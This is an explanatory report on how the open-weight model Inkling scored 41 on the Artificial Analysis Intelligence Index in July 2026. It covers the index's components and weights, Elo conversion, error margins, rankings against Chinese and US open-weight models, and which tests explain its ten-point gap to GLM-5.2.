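# Inkling's standing on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in July 2026

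## What Inkling is and how the index was calculated

Inkling is a large language model that Thinking Machines Lab released on July 15, 2026. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models and publishes the results, gave Inkling 41 on its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of several tests on a scale from 0 to 100. Inkling was the lab's first production language model, though the lab had shown research previews before, according to Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026). Mira Murati, formerly chief technology officer of OpenAI, founded the San Francisco-based lab, according to Artificial Analysis' *Inkling Small lands within a point of Inkling* (2026).

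Anyone can download and run Inkling. Thinking Machines Lab published the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that turn an input into an output, under the Apache 2.0 license, which allows commercial use and modification. Such a model is called open-weight, because its training data and code may stay private. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) describes the training data only in broad terms, as public, third-party and synthetic material. The lab's *Inkling* (2026) gives the amount as 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. A token is a piece of text, often part of a word, that models read and write as a unit, and providers bill by the token. Inkling accepts text, images and audio, and answers in text. It can take in up to a million tokens at once, although the limit at launch was 256,000 on Tinker, the lab's service for fine-tuning (training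 an existing model further on one's own examples).

The full-precision version of Inkling needs at least 2 terabytes of graphics memory, which means eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or sixteen H200s, and a compressed version still needs 600 gigabytes. It needs this much because it stores 975 billion parameters, also called weights, though it uses only 41 billion of them, about 4%, to process any one token. *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* (2026), from Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, explains this design, known as a mixture of experts. Inkling has 256 small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing component that picks 6 of them for each token, while 2 further experts run on every token. All 975 billion parameters have to stay in memory because the next token may go to different experts, but the amount of computation per token depends on the 41 billion. This is why the two figures,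 total and active parameters, are usually given together.

Users of Inkling also set its reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it answers. Hugging Face lists seven levels, from "none" to "max", and reports a small informal trial of five image questions. On a question about which ingredients of a supplement interact, Inkling answered correctly at all three levels tried, using 1,893 tokens at medium effort, 2,367 at high and 3,688 at max. On a question about an infographic, it failed at medium with 1,378 tokens, succeeded at high with 3,859, and exceeded its 6,000-token budget at max. Five questions are far too few to measure how much extra tokens improve accuracy, but the trial shows that "max" is not always the best setting. An index score therefore applies to a model at one level of effort, which is why entries carry labels such as "GPT-5.5 (xhigh)".

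### Version 4.1 of the index

Artificial Analysis has revised the index many times since January 2024. Version 4.1 was current when Inkling was released, having been introduced a month earlier, on June 16, 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) described the revision as a shift toward agentic work, in which a model takes many steps with tools to finish a task instead of giving one answer. The firm replaced three agentic tests with newer, harder editions and dropped IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, because it no longer separated the leading models.

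Index points, the units of the 0–100 scale, can be compared only within the same version of the index. When version 4.0 replaced its predecessor, the top models' scores fell from 73 to 50 or below, as VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* reported, although the models had not become worse.

The arithmetic is simple. Each of ten components yields a score between 0 and 1, the firm multiplies that score by the component's weight, and the products add up to the index:

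Index = 20 × GDPval-AA v2 + 16 × Terminal-Bench 2.1 + 14 × τ³-Bench Banking + 12 × Humanity's Last Exam + 8 × AA-Omniscience accuracy + 8 × SciCode + 6 × GPQA + 6 × AA-LCR + 6 × CritPt + 4 × AA-Omniscience non-hallucination

A model that solves half of the Terminal-Bench tasks, for instance, collects 8 of the 16 points on offer there.

| Component | Weight | Size of the test | What decides the score |
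|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 220 tasks | AI judges compare pairs of submissions |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 89 tasks | Automated tests |
| τ³-Bench Banking | 14% | 97 tasks | Final state of a database, with some AI judging |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 2,158 questions | AI grader compares with a reference answer |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 8% | 6,000 questions | AI grader |
| SciCode | 8% | Programming sub-problems | Running the code |
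| GPQA | 6% | 198 questions | Matching the chosen letter |
| AA-LCR | 6% | 100 questions | AI grader compares with a reference answer |
| CritPt | 6% | 70 problems | The test makers' grading server |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 4% | The same 6,000 questions | AI grader |

The three agentic tests at the top of the table carry exactly half of the weight.

### What the nine tests ask

GDPval-AA v2 counts for more than any other test. Its 220 tasks come from GDPval, a collection that OpenAI published in 2025 to cover real work in 44 occupations. In a sample task shown by Artificial Analysis, the model must draw the stage plot for a band with a bassist, two singers, a guitarist and a drummer, and add numbered lists of the inputs and monitor outputs. The model works in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer, where it can run code, search the web and open the reference files. It has up to 250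 turns and must hand in finished files. AI judges then compare two models' files for the same task, without knowing which model made which, and pick the better set. In version 4.1, three leading models took turns as judge.

A harness is the software that gives a model its tools, limits and instructions during a test. For GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis uses its own harness, Stirrup, whose code is public. Terminal-Bench 2.1 uses Terminus 2. The benchmark has 89 tasks, in areas such as software engineering, system administration and security, which the model must complete by typing commands at a computer terminal. The model gets credit for a task only if all of that task's automated tests pass. Artificial Analysis runs each task three times and averages the results.

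τ³-Bench Banking, from the company Sierra, puts the model in the job of a bank's customer-service agent. About 700 interlinked policy documents, some 195,000 tokens in all, hold the bank's rules. The model has to find the rule that applies, talk to a customer whom another AI model plays, and make the right changes to the account in the right order. Some of the tools it needs appear only in the documents, so a model that searches badly will not even know that they exist. Grading depends on what the bank's database contains at the end, for example whether the model opened a dispute or issued a provisional credit. A courteous conversation earns nothing if the record is wrong.

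In the other six tests, the model answers without tools. Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety, consists of very hard academic questions in mathematics, the natural sciences and the humanities. Its makers kept questions that were difficult for models from 2024. Artificial Analysis uses only the 2,158 of the 2,500 questions that need no image. GPQA Diamond, the subset of GPQA that the index uses, has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. A short script extracts the chosen letter. CritPt has 70 unpublished, research-level physics problems. The answers are numbers, formulas or small programs that the test makers' server can check.

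In SciCode, models write Python programs that solve scientific computing problems one step at a time. The prompt includes background notes by scientists, and Artificial Analysis scores each step by running the code. Until September 2026, the code had to finish within 60 seconds. Artificial Analysis then raised the limit to 300 seconds, saying that slow but correct programs had been failing. The shorter limit slightly lowered the version 4.1 scores of models that tend to write such programs.

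In AA-LCR, short for long-context reasoning, the model receives about 100,000 tokens of documents, such as company reports, legal texts and government consultations, and must answer a question that requires connecting several of them. The test has 100 questions, and the firm later corrected the answer keys for 16 of them. Because the test counts for 6% of the index, a model wrongly marked down on all 16 would have lost just under one index point.

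The index has ten components from nine tests because AA-Omniscience supplies two. This test has 6,000 factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering, and a model may decline to answer. One component is accuracy, the share of all questions that the model gets right. The other is 1 minus the hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions that the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer.

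Accuracy and hallucination rate can move the score in opposite directions, as an invented example shows (leaving partly correct answers aside). Suppose a model gets 30 questions in 100 right, gets 42 wrong, and declines 28. Its accuracy is 0.30 and its hallucination rate is 42/70, or 0.60, which gives 8 × 0.30 + 4 × 0.40 = 4.0 index points. If it instead guessed on the 28 and got 7 right, its accuracy would rise to 0.37, but its hallucination rate would rise to 1 and its total would fall to about 3.0. Guessing therefore lowers the score here, presumably by design. However, a model that declined every question would also score 4.0 points, the same as the model that answered 30% correctly.

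The number of questions in a test also affects how much each one counts toward the index. Solving one Terminal-Bench task in all three attempts adds 16/89, or about 0.18, index points, while a correct answer in Humanity's Last Exam adds about 0.006. Five or six Terminal-Bench tasks can therefore change a model's score by about one point.

### From an Elo rating to a score between 0 and 1

Eight of the nine tests produce shares of one kind or another, which fit into the formula as they are. GDPval-AA v2 produces only verdicts of the form "this submission is better than that one". To turn these into numbers, Artificial Analysis uses Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. If model A has the rating R_A and model B the rating R_B, the share of comparisons that A should win, with a tie as half a win, is

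E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

The predicted win rate depends only on the difference between two models' ratings. Equal ratings imply a 50% win rate, a lead of 100 points implies 64%, 200 points 76% and 400 points 91%. The firm fits all the models' ratings together so that the predicted win rates match the judges' verdicts as closely as possible.

The 400 in the formula is the standard value, and a published example is consistent with it. *GDPval-AA v2*, a July 2026 wiki article on systems-analysis.ru, reports ratings of 1890 and 1769 for two models on an older scale of the same test, and an implied win rate of about 67%. The formula gives 66.7% for those ratings.

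Predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 to every rating would not change them. Version 4.1 anchors the scale by setting the work of human professionals at 1000. A model rated 1200 should therefore win about three in four AI-judged comparisons against this human baseline.

The last step turns the rating into a score:

score = (Elo − 500) / 2000, cut off at 0 and 1

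It is a fairly safe inference that version 4.1 applied this rule to GDPval-AA v2. Artificial Analysis's current methodology gives the rule for AA-Briefcase, an office-work test that joined the index in September, but its entry for GDPval-AA, which has since left the index, includes no conversion. The cut-off at 0 and 1 comes from Raschka, who keeps his own comparison of models and reads the AA-Briefcase rule that way. While version 4.1 was in force, the wiki systems-analysis.ru recorded the same formula for GDPval-AA v2 and cited the firm's methodology for it. The wiki is a secondary source and dates the launch of version 4.1 a day too early, so it would be weak evidence alone. But on Artificial Analysis's August home page, a chart of "agentic real-world work tasks" is labelled "(Elo-500)/2000". That description fits GDPval-AA v2, and AA-Briefcase appears separately on the page.

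Under this rule, a lead of 100 Elo points is worth one index point, because the test's 2000-point rating range corresponds to 20 index points. The human baseline of 1000 gives a score of 0.25, or 5 index points. Claude Fable 5, the leader in June with a rating of 1818, gets 0.659, or about 13.2 points. No model comes close to the full 20, which would take a rating of 2500. A model with that rating would lose to the human baseline about once in 5,600 comparisons.

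Elo ratings also drift as new models join the comparisons. According to systems-analysis.ru, the firm freezes a model's index rating on the day it adds the model. This keeps the published scores steady, but it means that two models may enter the index with ratings from different months. Claude Fable 5's rating fell from 1818 in June to roughly 1756 in July, which would have lowered its index score by 0.6 points without the freeze. The ratings are also uncertain. On the older scale, the wiki gives 95% intervals of about 25 to 40 Elo points either way, equivalent to 0.25 to 0.4 index points.

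### Strengths and limits of the design

The index's main strength is that one outside firm runs every model the same way. A lab that tests its own model can choose the harness, the prompt and the number of attempts, so even honest results may not be comparable with a rival's. Artificial Analysis sends identical prompts to all models, as *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes, and runs them in the same harness with the same limits. The prompts contain instructions but no worked examples. A few settings vary. Artificial Analysis samples reasoning models at a temperature of 0.6 (a measure of randomness in the output) unless the lab recommends another value, and allows each one as much output as its maker permits. These exceptions seem reasonable, since a model should run as its makers intend, and they leave little room for a lab to inflate its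 score. A difference of several points between two models under version 4.1 is therefore most likely due to the models and their effort settings.

The index measures a narrower range of abilities than its name suggests. Artificial Analysis describes it as "primarily text-based" and English-language, and tests speech, vision and multilingual ability separately. This affects Inkling more than most models, because audio input is one of its distinguishing features and no component of version 4.1 measures it. Image input helps only in GDPval-AA, whose harness includes a tool for viewing pictures, since the firm leaves out the image questions in Humanity's Last Exam. According to systems-analysis.ru, the office tasks come from American occupations and require a single well-specified product in one pass, without the redrafting and consulting others that fill much of a real job.

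Other AI models do much of the grading. They judge which answers are correct or better in GDPval-AA v2, Humanity's Last Exam, AA-Omniscience and AA-LCR, which together make up 50% of the index's weight. The wiki cites OpenAI's own study of GDPval, in which an automated grader agreed with human experts about 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time. That grader was not the panel Artificial Analysis uses, so the figure is only a rough guide. Using a panel of three judges offsets the quirks of any one judge, but not a preference they may all share, such as one for polished formatting.

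The evidence is more direct for the three question-and-answer tests. Under version 4.1, GPT-4o graded Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3 235B graded AA-LCR, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview graded AA-Omniscience. On August 6, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced all three graders with a newer model and also updated the banking test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, and the largest change was a gain of 2.7 points. Grading errors of that size could change the order of models with similar scores but could not produce a ten-point gap.

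Test questions that circulate publicly can also end up in a model's training data, and the model may then recall an answer instead of working it out. A later table by Artificial Analysis lists AA-Omniscience and CritPt as the only tests from version 4.1 with private questions or answers. Together they make up 18% of the index's weight. Outsiders cannot check Inkling's training data for leaked questions because the lab describes the data only as public, third-party and synthetic. The same is true of any rival whose training data is private, so the problem affects all such scores and does not clearly favor or disadvantage Inkling.

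Finally, the weights, such as 14% for customer service at a bank and 6% for research physics, are a matter of judgment. Version 4.0 gave a quarter of the weight to each of four categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability. Version 4.1 raised the agents category, which includes GDPval-AA and the banking test, to 34%, and lowered coding and scientific reasoning to 24% each and general ability to 18%. An imaginary model that scores 20 on agents and 60 on each of the other categories would get 50 with equal weights and 46.4 with the version 4.1 weights. Artificial Analysis has a sensible case for the shift, since people increasingly use models as agents. But someone who wants a model to answer hard science questions, or to transcribe and discuss a recording, would choose other weights and might well rank the models differently.

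## Where a score of 41 placed Inkling in July 2026

On the day of its release, Inkling had the highest score of any US open-weight model. Among the open-weight models whose scores Artificial Analysis gave in its June and July articles, it came sixth, behind five from China. The best closed models, which their makers offer only as a service, were up to 19 points ahead.

The table covers models released by July 15, all scored on version 4.1. Each date is when an article giving the score was published, so some dates are later than the model's release.

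| Model | Developer | Kind | Score | Date of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | Closed | 60 | July 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | Closed | 59 | July 17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | Closed | 56 | July 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | Closed | 55 | July 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Closed | 55 | June 16 |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | Closed | 54 | July 17 |
| GLM-5.2 | Z AI | Open-weight, China | 51 | June 16 |
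| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | Closed | 51 | July 17 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | Meta | Closed | 51 | July 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Google | Closed | 46 | June 16 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Open-weight, China | 44 | June 16 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax | Open-weight, China | 44 | June 16 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | Open-weight, China | 43 | June 16 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | Xiaomi | Open-weight, China | 42 | June 16 |
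| **Inkling** | **Thinking Machines Lab** | **Open-weight, US** | **41** | **July 15** |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | Open-weight, China | 40 | July 30 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z AI | Open-weight, China | about 40 | June 16 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Nvidia | Open-weight, US | 38 | July 15 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax | Open-weight, China | 38 | July 30 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Google | Open-weight, US | 29 | July 15 |
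| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | Open-weight, US | 24 | July 15 |

Most of the closed models' scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026). GLM-5.1's score is GLM-5.2's score minus 11 points, the improvement reported in Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026).

Seven open-weight models, including Inkling, scored between 40 and 44. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, scored seven points higher than the next open-weight model, so its ten-point lead over Inkling owes as much to its own unusual strength as to Inkling's place among the rest. Active parameter count does not explain the order. GLM-5.2 uses 40 billion active parameters, almost the same as Inkling's 41 billion, while MiniMax-M3 reached 44 with 23 billion and DeepSeek V4 Flash reached 40 with 13 billion.

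### The US lead before Inkling

Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra had held the US open-weight lead for about six weeks. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, announced the model on May 31 in a keynote at the Computex trade fair, and Nvidia released it on June 4. Artificial Analysis' *Nemotron 3 Ultra launch announced* (2026) gave it 48 on version 4.0 of the index. Google's Gemma 4 31B, the previous US open-weight leader, had 39, Nvidia's smaller Nemotron 3 Super had 36, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b had 33.

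The move to version 4.1 lowered the scores of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Google's Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b by nine or ten points each and left their order unchanged. When Inkling overtook Nemotron, Nemotron was still nine points ahead of Gemma.

China's lead over the United States in open-weight models changed more in those weeks. Before GLM-5.2, the best Chinese models scored 44 on version 4.1, six points above Nemotron 3 Ultra, the best US model. GLM-5.2 widened the gap to 13 points in mid-June, and Inkling narrowed it to 10 a month later.

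### Kimi K3 and the other releases of late July

Grok 4.5, GPT-5.6 and Muse Spark 1.1 all came out in the week before Inkling, and the Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, the day after Inkling's release. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Kimi K3 at 57, third among all models and six points above GLM-5.2.

At first, however, Kimi K3 was not an open-weight model. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that Moonshot AI offered it only through its own service and promised to release the weights on July 27. Until then, outside developers could not inspect, modify or run it themselves. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, reported that the weights appeared on Hugging Face that day under a modified MIT license. The gap between the best Chinese and the best US open-weight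 model therefore stayed at ten points for twelve days after Inkling's release, then widened to 16.

| From | Best Chinese open-weight model | Best US open-weight model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-June | GLM-5.2 (51) | Nemotron 3 Ultra (38) | 13 |
| July 15 | GLM-5.2 (51) | Inkling (41) | 10 |
| July 27 | Kimi K3 (57) | Inkling (41) | 16 |

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters to Inkling's 975 billion, and Willison (2026) gives its download size as 1.56 terabytes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. Few organizations have the hardware to run it, though few can run full-precision Inkling either. For someone running a model on their own machines, GLM-5.2 probably remained the more relevant rival.

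Thinking Machines Lab released Inkling-Small on July 30. It has 276 billion total and 12 billion active parameters, each less than a third of Inkling's count, and scored 40, one point below Inkling. In the results Artificial Analysis published, Inkling-Small did slightly better than Inkling on five tests, including SciCode (49% against 46%) and Humanity's Last Exam (32% against 30%), and equally well on Terminal-Bench. It did much worse on the banking test (15% against 24%) and answered 31% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, against Inkling's 40%. Under the index's version 4.1 weights, those two deficits lowered its score by about 1.3 and 0.7 points, which outweighed its small gains elsewhere.

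A day later DeepSeek updated V4 Flash without changing its size or price, and its score rose from 40 to 50. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported gains on every test, with the largest on agentic tests. The model's GDPval-AA v2 rating rose from 1189 to 1559, which added 3.7 index points, and its Terminal-Bench score rose by 17 percentage points, which added another 2.7. Together with the banking test, these agentic tests account for about 7.5 of the ten points. V4 Flash, which has less than a third of Inkling's parameters and had been level with Inkling-Small the day before, now scored nine points higher than Inkling.

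The weights of the new V4 Flash were already public when the firm wrote in its article that it expected them "in the coming weeks". Willison (2026), in *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4-Flash-0731*, linked to the 167-gigabyte download on the same day. So Inkling ended July eighth among the open-weight models, two places below where it started, but still first among those from the United States. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5 had narrowly passed Claude Fable 5 on July 24 to lead the overall ranking.

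### How much a three-point lead means

Artificial Analysis announced Inkling's score of 41 without a margin of error. In August its home page mentioned 95% confidence intervals for the image and video leaderboards and for AA-Briefcase, but not for the index. Some evaluators publish an error estimate with each score. The research group Epoch AI, for example, runs most models 16 times on GPQA Diamond and plots one standard error on either side of the average.

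The number of tasks in each test is enough for a rough estimate. Inkling solved 55% of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1. Suppose that those tasks are a random draw from a large pool of similar ones, and that Inkling either solves a task or fails it. The standard error is the typical distance between its score on such a draw and its score on the whole pool:

√(0.55 × 0.45 / 89) ≈ 0.053

This is about 5 percentage points. Terminal-Bench contributes up to 16 points to the index, so the error is 16 × 0.053, or about 0.8 index points.

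Attempting each task three times reduces this error to somewhere between 3 and 5 percentage points. The repeats average out the luck of a single attempt, but not the luck of which tasks are in the test. The error would fall to 3 points, or 0.5 index points, if Inkling had the same 55% chance on every task, because the 267 attempts would then be as good as 267 separate tasks. It would stay at 5 if Inkling always solved certain tasks and always failed the others, because the repeats would then add no information.

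The error on the difference between two models is smaller than their separate errors suggest, provided that both take the same tasks. A set of unusually hard tasks lowers both scores and leaves the difference roughly where it was. In statistical terms,

variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

and the covariance is large when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks. Suppose model A solves 49 of the 89 tasks and model B solves 44, with 38 tasks in common. A alone then solves 11 tasks and B alone solves 6, so A leads by 5 tasks, or 5.6 percentage points. If the models had taken two separate sets of 89 tasks, the standard error of this lead would be 7.5 points. With the same set, only the 17 tasks on which they differ matter, and the error is √(17 − 5²/89) / 89, or 4.6 points.

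The errors of the individual tests partly offset one another in the overall index. Terminal-Bench contributes the most error, about 0.8 points, followed by the 97-task banking test, at about 0.6. Each of the other components adds roughly 0.3 or less. The square root of the sum of the squares of these errors gives a standard error of a little under 1.2 points for Inkling's score. The error on the difference between two models would be about 1.6 points if their results were unrelated, and about 1.2 if their results had a correlation of 0.5, which is a reasonable guess.

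Inkling's three-point lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra is therefore about 1.8 to 2.6 times its standard error. Two equally capable models would score at least that far apart between 1% and 7% of the time. Rounding adds some doubt, since the true difference between scores of 41 and 38 could be anything from two to four points. Inkling is probably better at the kind of work the index covers, but the lead doesn't prove it. DeepSeek V4 Pro and MiniMax-M3 led Inkling by the same three points, so the evidence for their leads is as strong as the evidence for Inkling's lead among US models. MiMo-V2.5-Pro's one-point lead is almost no evidence that it is better than Inkling, while GLM-5.2's ten-point lead is far too large to be explained by chance.

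This estimate concerns how well the scores would carry over to new tasks. Repeating the same tests should produce less variation. Before Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra, Artificial Analysis tested it with its weights stored in two number formats, one more compressed than the other. The scores were 47.7 and 48.2 on version 4.0 (*NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra released*, 2026). A half-point difference between two nearly identical models suggests that a rerun alone would seldom erase a three-point lead, though one pair of runs is limited evidence.

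Almost half of Inkling's three-point lead over Nemotron 3 Ultra comes from the banking test, a set of 97 simulated conversations with bank customers. Inkling scored 23.7% on it and Nemotron 3 Ultra 13.8%, which accounts for 1.4 index points. Their GDPval-AA v2 ratings, 1238 and 1164, add 0.7 points, and Humanity's Last Exam adds 0.4. These results come from Thinking Machines Lab's model card, which covers both models, and its figures for Inkling on the tests used here match those of Artificial Analysis after rounding. Without the banking test, Inkling would still have been ahead, but by less than two points, and a lead that small could easily be chance.

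AA-Omniscience makes little difference to the total, although the two models behave very differently on it. Nemotron 3 Ultra's hallucination rate was 29% in June, while Inkling's was 63%. Nemotron's published net score on the test, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, was −1, which implies that it got about 22% of the questions right. Inkling got 40% right. Compared with Nemotron, Inkling gains about 1.5 index points from knowing more and loses about 1.4 from guessing more often. Someone who needs a model that says when it doesn't know the answer might prefer Nemotron, whatever the overall ranking.

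### What "US model" means here

Artificial Analysis called Inkling the leading open-weight release "from a U.S. lab", so "U.S." refers to the developer. Thinking Machines Lab Inc. has its office in San Francisco, and it trained the model from scratch instead of modifying another company's, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*. Some of the training data came from outside the U.S., because in the last phase of training the lab used text generated by other open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

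This phase, called post-training, turns a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions and solves problems. According to Raschka, the lab first trained Inkling to reproduce example responses written by Kimi K2.5 and other "teacher" models. It then used most of the post-training computation for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that led to good results. Inkling made more than 30 million such attempts.

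Inkling learned from the output of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 but contains none of its parameters. The company behind the coding tool Cursor, by contrast, built its own coding model on Kimi K2.5 itself, as The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling* notes. Thinking Machines Lab's *Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI Model* (2026), a disclosure for the European market, lists Inkling's "model dependencies" as "N/A". The model card includes Kimi K2.5 in its results table for comparison but does not name it as a source of the synthetic training data.

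It is unknown how much that contribution added to the score of 41, because the lab has not published results for a version of Inkling trained without it, but comparing Inkling with its teacher, Kimi K2.5, gives some indication. In the lab's model card, the two models score about the same on hard academic questions, with 29.7% for Inkling and 29.4% for Kimi on Humanity's Last Exam, and 87.2% and 87.9% on GPQA Diamond. Inkling does much better on agentic work, with 23.7% against 14.2% on the banking test and a rating of 1238 against 1009 on GDPval-AA v2. That rating gap implies that Inkling would win almost four in five comparisons with Kimi. Imitating Kimi could hardly have produced this advantage on its own. It more likely came from the reinforcement learning, the other teacher models or Inkling's own pretraining, though Kimi's examples may well have made the later training quicker or cheaper.

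## Which tests account for the ten-point gap to GLM-5.2

Inkling's ten-point deficit comes mainly from two agentic tests. GLM-5.2 did much better on Terminal-Bench, which accounts for about 3.7 points, and on GDPval-AA v2, which accounts for about 2.9. GLM-5.2's lower hallucination rate adds 1.4 points to the gap, Humanity's Last Exam adds 1.2, and CritPt adds 1.0. Inkling answers more factual questions correctly, which narrows the gap by 1.2.

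### Rebuilding the two scores

These figures are reconstructed by multiplying each model's published results by the weights Artificial Analysis announced for version 4.1. The results for GLM-5.2 come from Artificial Analysis' June article on that model. Those for Inkling come from the firm's July articles on Inkling and Inkling-Small, with the decimals for the banking test and Humanity's Last Exam taken from the lab's model card. The GDPval-AA ratings go through the Elo conversion before weighting.

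| Component | Weight | Inkling's result | Inkling's points | GLM-5.2's result | GLM-5.2's points | GLM-5.2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16 | 55% | 8.80 | 78% | 12.48 | 3.68 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | 20 | 1238 | 7.38 | 1524 | 10.24 | 2.86 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 4 | 37% | 1.48 | 71.9% | 2.88 | 1.40 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 12 | 29.7% | 3.56 | 40% | 4.80 | 1.24 |
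| CritPt | 6 | 5% | 0.30 | 21% | 1.26 | 0.96 |
| τ³-Bench Banking | 14 | 23.7% | 3.32 | 27% | 3.78 | 0.46 |
| SciCode | 8 | 46% | 3.68 | 50% | 4.00 | 0.32 |
| GPQA | 6 | 87% | 5.22 | 89% | 5.34 | 0.12 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 8 | 40% | 3.20 | 25.1% | 2.01 | −1.19 |
| Sum of these nine | 94 | | 36.94 | | 46.78 | 9.84 |
| AA-LCR | 6 | 59–76% (inferred) | 3.56–4.56 | 71% | 4.26 | −0.30 to 0.70 |
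| **Total** | 100 | | **40.5–41.5** | | **51.04** | **9.5–10.5** |

The sums use unrounded points, so they can differ from the rows by 0.01.

GLM-5.2's ten components add up to 51.04, and its published score is 51. The match also supports the inferred conversion of Elo ratings, because GDPval-AA is weighted so heavily that an error of 0.05 in its converted score would have moved the total by a full point. GLM-5.2's rating had fallen from 1524 to 1514 by mid-July, but using the lower rating only reduces the total to 50.94.

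Inkling's total has a hole in it, because the articles do not state its score on AA-LCR, the test of reasoning over long documents. The other nine components come to 36.94. A published score of 41 means an unrounded score between 40.5 and 41.5, so AA-LCR must have supplied the difference:

(40.5 − 36.94) / 6 ≈ 59%  and  (41.5 − 36.94) / 6 ≈ 76%

A score of exactly 41 would imply an AA-LCR result of about 68%. The range in the table is a little too narrow because the inputs are also rounded. If every rounding error pointed the same way, the limits would be about 55% and 80%. Even so, the missing result can't change the gap much. Over the range in the table, AA-LCR moves it by between −0.3 and +0.7 points.

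### Terminal-Bench and GDPval-AA

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, GLM-5.2 completed the equivalent of about 69 of the 89 tasks and Inkling about 49. This 23-percentage-point lead is too large to attribute to luck, since its standard error is at most about 7 points. Artificial Analysis ran both models in the same harness. The lab's own score for Inkling is higher, at 63.8%, but it isn't comparable because, according to Raschka, it came from an internal harness.

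Inkling's 55% was an ordinary result for an open-weight model of the time. Vals AI, another testing firm, ran the benchmark with the same harness as Artificial Analysis and measured 53.6% for both Kimi K2.6 and MiniMax-M3, 56.9% for GLM-5.1 and 57.3% for MiMo-V2.5-Pro. Inkling-Small scored 55.1% with Vals AI and 55% with Artificial Analysis, the same as Inkling. The two firms agree less closely on GLM-5.1, which Artificial Analysis put at 62%, five points higher than Vals AI did. Still, it seems fairly clear that GLM-5.2 was the exception on this test, and that Inkling scored about the same as the Chinese models other than GLM-5.2.

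On GDPval-AA v2, by contrast, several Chinese models were well ahead of Inkling. GLM-5.2's lead of 286 Elo points implies that the AI judges would prefer its files to Inkling's about 84% of the time. In June, GLM-5.2 was rated about level with GPT-5.5, one of OpenAI's best models. MiniMax-M3 was rated 1418 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 1328, which implies that they would win about 74% and 63% of their comparisons with Inkling.

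In its launch article, Artificial Analysis wrote that Inkling "stands out on agentic performance", citing its leads over Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash on GDPval-AA and the banking test. The comparisons are correct, but the choice of rivals favors Inkling. Office work was one of the areas where it scored lower than GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The banking test contributes little to the gap, even though it has the third-largest weight in the index. GLM-5.2 completed the task in 27% of the 97 conversations and Inkling in 23.7%, a difference of about three conversations that could easily be due to chance. Neither model could do the job reliably, so each missed more than ten of the test's fourteen points.

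The three agentic tests together account for 7.0 points of the gap. They make up half of the index, and GLM-5.2 would lead by 14 points if that half were scored alone out of 100. Scored the same way, the other half, where models answer questions without tools, would give GLM-5.2 a lead of 5 to 7 points.

### Science questions

Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt, a research-physics test, together account for 2.2 points of the gap. GLM-5.2 leads by ten percentage points on Humanity's Last Exam, which is about 220 more correct answers out of 2,158, so chance explains almost none of that lead. CritPt has only 70 problems, of which GLM-5.2 solved the equivalent of about 15 and Inkling three or four.

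In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) compared the leading Chinese models Kimi K2.6, MiMo-V2.5-Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The three scored between 34% and 36% on Humanity's Last Exam and between 4% and 12% on CritPt, the physics test, while GPT-5.5 scored 44% and 27%. Inkling's 30% on the exam was below all three, and its 5% on CritPt was near the bottom of their range. GLM-5.2, at 40% and 21%, was closer to GPT-5.5 than to the other Chinese models.

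The gap is almost zero on GPQA, where both models score near 90%, and it is small on SciCode. Separating models like these now takes harder questions than those in older multiple-choice science tests, so comparing Inkling and GLM-5.2 only on GPQA would make them look equally good at science.

### Weights and model size

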